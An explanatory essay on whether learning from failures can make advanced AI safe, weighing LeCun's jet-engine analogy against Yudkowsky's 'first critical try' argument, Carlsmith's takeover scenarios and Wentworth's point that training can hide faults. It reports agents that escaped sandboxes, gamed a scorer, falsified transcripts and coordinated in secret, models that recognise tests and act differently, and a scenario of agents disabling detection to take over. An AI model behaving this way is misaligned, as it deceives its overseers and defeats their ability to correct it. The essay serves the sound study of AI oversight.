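Slower AI development would give people more time to learn from failures, but they can learn only from failures they notice and survive. Some researchers expect people to do both, because engineers have made other dangerous machines safe by refining them. Others expect a sufficiently capable AI to hide its faults until it can do harm that nobody can correct. The two groups disagree largely about how far lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones.

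### The comparison with jet engines

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, often compares AI with jet engines. In 2023 he said that worrying about how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody had built a turbojet then, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his view that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aircraft did. He says mistakes along the way "may hurt some people" but will not wipe out humanity.

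In an interview with TIME, Yann LeCun imagined engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand passengers without testing it. He said this would be stupid, and that nobody would build a superintelligent system that way either. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safer.

Testing did not prevent the Comet crashes. Aviation could learn from its crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, so LeCun's comparison depends on AI's mistakes being limited too. He expects this mainly because intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system able to rule humanity cannot appear suddenly. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he repeated the second reason in Seoul in October 2026 and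 added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

Neither reason is very reassuring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so with no sign of a drive to dominate anyone, and were mostly trying to find out how a test was scoring them. LeCun also said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because agents use software skills to break into computers, and AI companies use the same skills to speed up their research.

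*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun calling the Hugging Face break-in "totally preventable" and blaming "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He is probably right that better isolation would have prevented this attack, but that does not show that engineers will prevent the next failure. The second Comet crash happened even though a test on an aircraft that BOAC already owned could have prevented it.

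### Gradual progress and slow adoption

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment also depends on progress being gradual. OpenAI describes its release of ChatGPT as a "Rorschach test" because people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw a danger.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, agrees that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but he doubts that OpenAI's successive systems will always differ so little. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks several OpenAI releases were already jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning model, o1. He expects the most important jumps to come when a model becomes capable enough that existing safety methods stop working, because the model would then become more dangerous and harder to control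 at the same time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), put more weight on the speed of adoption. Developers may produce a new model in months, but businesses, hospitals and governments can take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. Adoption also tends to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. On this view, people will notice many failures while society still depends little on AI, which leaves time to change laws and improve defences.

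This is a good argument about harms from using AI, such as a hospital's use of an unreliable diagnostic tool. Slow adoption keeps exposure low while people learn. But it gives much less protection against an AI company's own agents. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, and AI companies are among the quickest to adopt their own products.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to its old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a single jump. Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release and later led the company's policy research, calls this a rewriting of history. He asked rhetorically how much of the caution depended on expecting a jump, and answered "None of it" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

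OpenAI gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration, then released smaller versions of the model first and the full version months later. Brundage says OpenAI shared lessons at each step and that many security experts thanked the company for its caution. Critics at the time thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, perhaps for publicity.

Brundage seems right that this staged release was good iterative practice, whatever OpenAI's staff believed about the future. OpenAI could not take back the smaller versions once it had published their weights, but it could still withhold the full model if the smaller ones caused trouble. The full model turned out to do little harm, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019. Engineers at web companies likewise keep running trial releases even though most reveal no serious problems.

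Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's account suggested that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before delaying a release. A company that required such evidence would learn little from precursors, which are useful because they arrive before the evidence is overwhelming. Mowshowitz similarly argues that iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. By that standard, OpenAI did better in 2026 than Brundage feared, since it paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

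### The argument that there will be only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that learning from failure cannot make the most capable AI safe. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) of a "first critical try" that people have to get right. He gives a longer version of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It has four steps:

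1. Developers will eventually build AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. Until then, they can experiment only on AI that could not.
3. The two situations are so different that a safety method may work in the first and fail in the second.
4. If the method fails in the second, nobody will be left to improve it.

*The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, supports the first step by arguing that AI will not stop at human ability. MIRI expects that once AI is as general as a person, superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) will quickly follow.

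Yudkowsky uses space probes to illustrate the third step. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, had flown other probes and could test parts on the ground, but they could not fully reproduce 11 months in space.

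A built-in way to correct a system helps only while it works. The Viking 1 lander operated on Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates. When CrowdStrike's update disabled computers, technicians could still reach them in person.

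Critics often reply that developers can learn a great deal from weaker models. Yudkowsky agrees, but claims that the lessons will not be enough. NASA had learned a lot from earlier missions, and Mars Observer still failed, though it nearly succeeded. In the online discussion of *Irretrievability*, several people concluded that the real disagreement is about how much will carry over from one AI to another, and one pointed out that historical examples cannot settle this.

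### Could any AI take control?

The second step is true by definition, since an experiment on an AI that could kill everyone would not be safe, and the fourth follows almost automatically from the others. The first and third are less certain. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) examines the first by asking which AI systems would have to act for humanity to lose control, and he distinguishes four situations.

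| Who could take control | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | It tries, without help from other agents | Spread power and strengthen defences so that no single agent could win |
| A group of agents | They agree to try together | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and keep agents from communicating secretly |
| Many agents over a short period | They seek power separately at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Blocking communication would not be enough |
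| Many agents over a long period | They seek power separately, perhaps months apart | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith does not think that a single agent will inevitably become able to take over, and argues that people should try to make sure none can. But restraining one very capable agent may require other capable agents, which could then cooperate with it. One defence would be to prevent agents from communicating secretly. The Hugging Face break-in suggests this would be hard, because about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another through a shared software service.

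The last row of the table concerns whether people have time to learn from one failure before the next. If one agent escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to correct the first failure, but if the escapes are three days apart, they may still be working out what happened. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay said more generally that people lose control of a system when it goes off course faster than they can correct it.

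There may also be more than one critical try. Suppose developers build 30 systems that could each take control, and each has a 2% chance of attempting to. If the chances are independent, the probability that none does is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Getting the first system right would therefore not be enough, and faster development would bring the later ones sooner.

### How much will carry over?

Carlsmith doubts the third step mainly because people sometimes succeed at a difficult project on the first attempt. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones to teach them what they needed. So the third step holds only if safer conditions cannot be similar enough.

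Yudkowsky argues that safe tests cannot show how a capable AI will behave when failure would be catastrophic, because the AI will be able to tell the two situations apart. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. This argument is stronger than the comparison with space probes, because a faulty valve on a probe can't choose when to leak. It also shows why AI might improve gradually without giving gradual warning of dangerous failures.

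Suppose four successive models improve steadily at evading their developer's monitors, with a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of success. If every model tries whenever evasion would help with a task, the monitors will catch nine out of ten attempts by the first model, and the developer will have plenty of failures to study. If models with the same abilities try only when they are more likely than not to succeed, the first two will make no attempts, and the third will succeed six times out of ten.

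The evidence so far looks more like the first case. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in took risks for little benefit, and METR's May 2026 report described 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, had predicted that deceptive behaviour might appear before models could deceive people competently, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. That prediction has held up fairly well. However, a model waiting for better odds would not have shown up in any of these reports.

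Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that even if developers cannot reliably give a model the right goals, they can prioritize building and testing safeguards that catch and correct a model with the wrong ones. This is a sensible plan for models that people can still control. But a sufficiently capable model might disable the safeguards, much as a faulty command to the Viking 1 lander cut off the contact that engineers needed to correct the mistake.

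### Faults that training hides

Some failures could stay hidden even if no AI is waiting for a chance to misbehave. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) compares AI training with a software company that pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The programmers fix some faults, but they also write programs that fail without an error message, because that earns the same reward. The manager sees steadily fewer error messages while customers have more and more trouble.

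Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, has the same defect. It corrects the faults people notice and favours those they overlook. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. Users' ratings encouraged flattery in GPT-4o, and the resulting model then appeared to be an improvement in OpenAI's trial. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified some of their own transcripts while looking for ways to fool the scoring system. But users recognised the extreme form of GPT-4o's flattery within days. The milder flattery in the previous version fits Wentworth's argument better, because OpenAI considered that version good enough to restore.

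People may also miss a danger because they never thought to look for it. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. Tests of the generator would never reveal that danger. CrowdStrike's engineers made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale, because none of their tests or early updates required Falcon to read the missing item.

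Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of a fault that takes decades to appear. Countries did eventually ban it, so learning from failure was very slow but did not break down completely. Wentworth considers a similar objection to his argument, that large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that people have lacked the technology to wipe themselves out easily. His argument about extinction therefore depends on something like Yudkowsky's first step, that AI will be powerful enough to cause it. He doesn't need that premise to argue that training can hide faults, and the evidence that it can is already quite good.

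### When the thing under test knows it is a test

Recent system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, describe models that show signs of recognising tests. Unlike an aircraft under inspection, such a model may behave differently because it is being tested, so the earlier estimate of how many uses it takes to see a fault may not hold during testing.

If a fault appears once in 1,000 tasks, developers need about 3,000 realistic tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They need about 30,000 if the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests and behaves well in all of those, and no number is enough if it recognises every test.

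Good test results are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Recognising a test is not evidence of bad intentions, though, because the model may still behave the same way in real use. Recognition also makes little difference to faults in the systems around a model, such as the ones that sent Claude's users to the wrong servers. Developers can also watch models during real work, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but they may discover a dangerous fault only after it has done some harm.

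### Whether there will be another warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, called it a major warning and possibly the last one. The investigators found large teams of agents pursuing long projects, whereas Cotra had assumed beforehand that a few agents had escaped separately. Some agents volunteered to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn about the scoring system. Six months earlier, the typical public case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers.

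Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it, and recruit more capable models as the company builds them. The company hands over more of its work to these models, and governments come to depend on them too. In late August 2026, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to start such an operation within six months. Later groups of agents might hide better, and companies might cover up what they found, so people might not get another warning this clear.

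"More than halfway" is a judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. Agents would need to do several things they have not yet done, such as staying hidden for months from people looking for them and winning over each new model. But Cotra's worry about detection has strong support. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until a week after it ended, even though those agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

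Several other break-ins came to light soon afterwards, including Anthropic's three and the one at an Australian statistics portal. They are weak evidence that warnings are plentiful or that people will easily catch more capable agents, because the agents involved had acted before Cotra wrote and companies had taken weeks or months to notice some of them. A commenter quoted in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, which covers an online exchange with LeCun, thought the amount of warning people would get was probably the more important disagreement for technical experts to debate.

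### What evidence would change each side's mind

Another year without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement between LeCun and Yudkowsky. LeCun would expect it because he thinks engineers correct their mistakes, and Yudkowsky could expect it because AI was not yet capable enough to cause one. Some other observations should change one side's mind.

LeCun would have more reason to worry if agents escaped from a sandbox that independent engineers had judged well designed, because he could no longer blame carelessness. OpenAI's argument from gradual progress would be weaker if a safeguard worked well on one model and failed on the next with no sign of trouble in between. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be weaker if AI caused severe harm before many organisations had adopted it, or if hospitals and power companies handed it critical decisions within a year or two.

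Yudkowsky and Soares should become more hopeful if developers correctly predicted, several times in a row, how a much more capable model would behave. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity would also help. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay hoped that such tools could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by revealing the problem in time. If Yudkowsky is right, some doubt would always remain because nobody can safely test the last step.

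Cotra's forecast extends to about the end of February 2027. It would look too pessimistic if outside researchers gave leading agents a realistic copy of a company's systems and the agents could not set up a hidden operation in it. It would look about right if investigators found a real operation that had run unnoticed for months.

The number of undiscovered failures is the hardest thing to measure. Developers could estimate it by deliberately training faults into a model and asking auditors to find them without being told what they are. If the auditors found 12 of 20, they would probably miss about 40% of faults that are equally hard to find. They could miss a larger share of natural faults, which might be harder to find, especially if the model were trying to conceal them. A low score would still be evidence against relying on noticing failures in time, and developers can run this test before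 a model is capable of irreversible harm.
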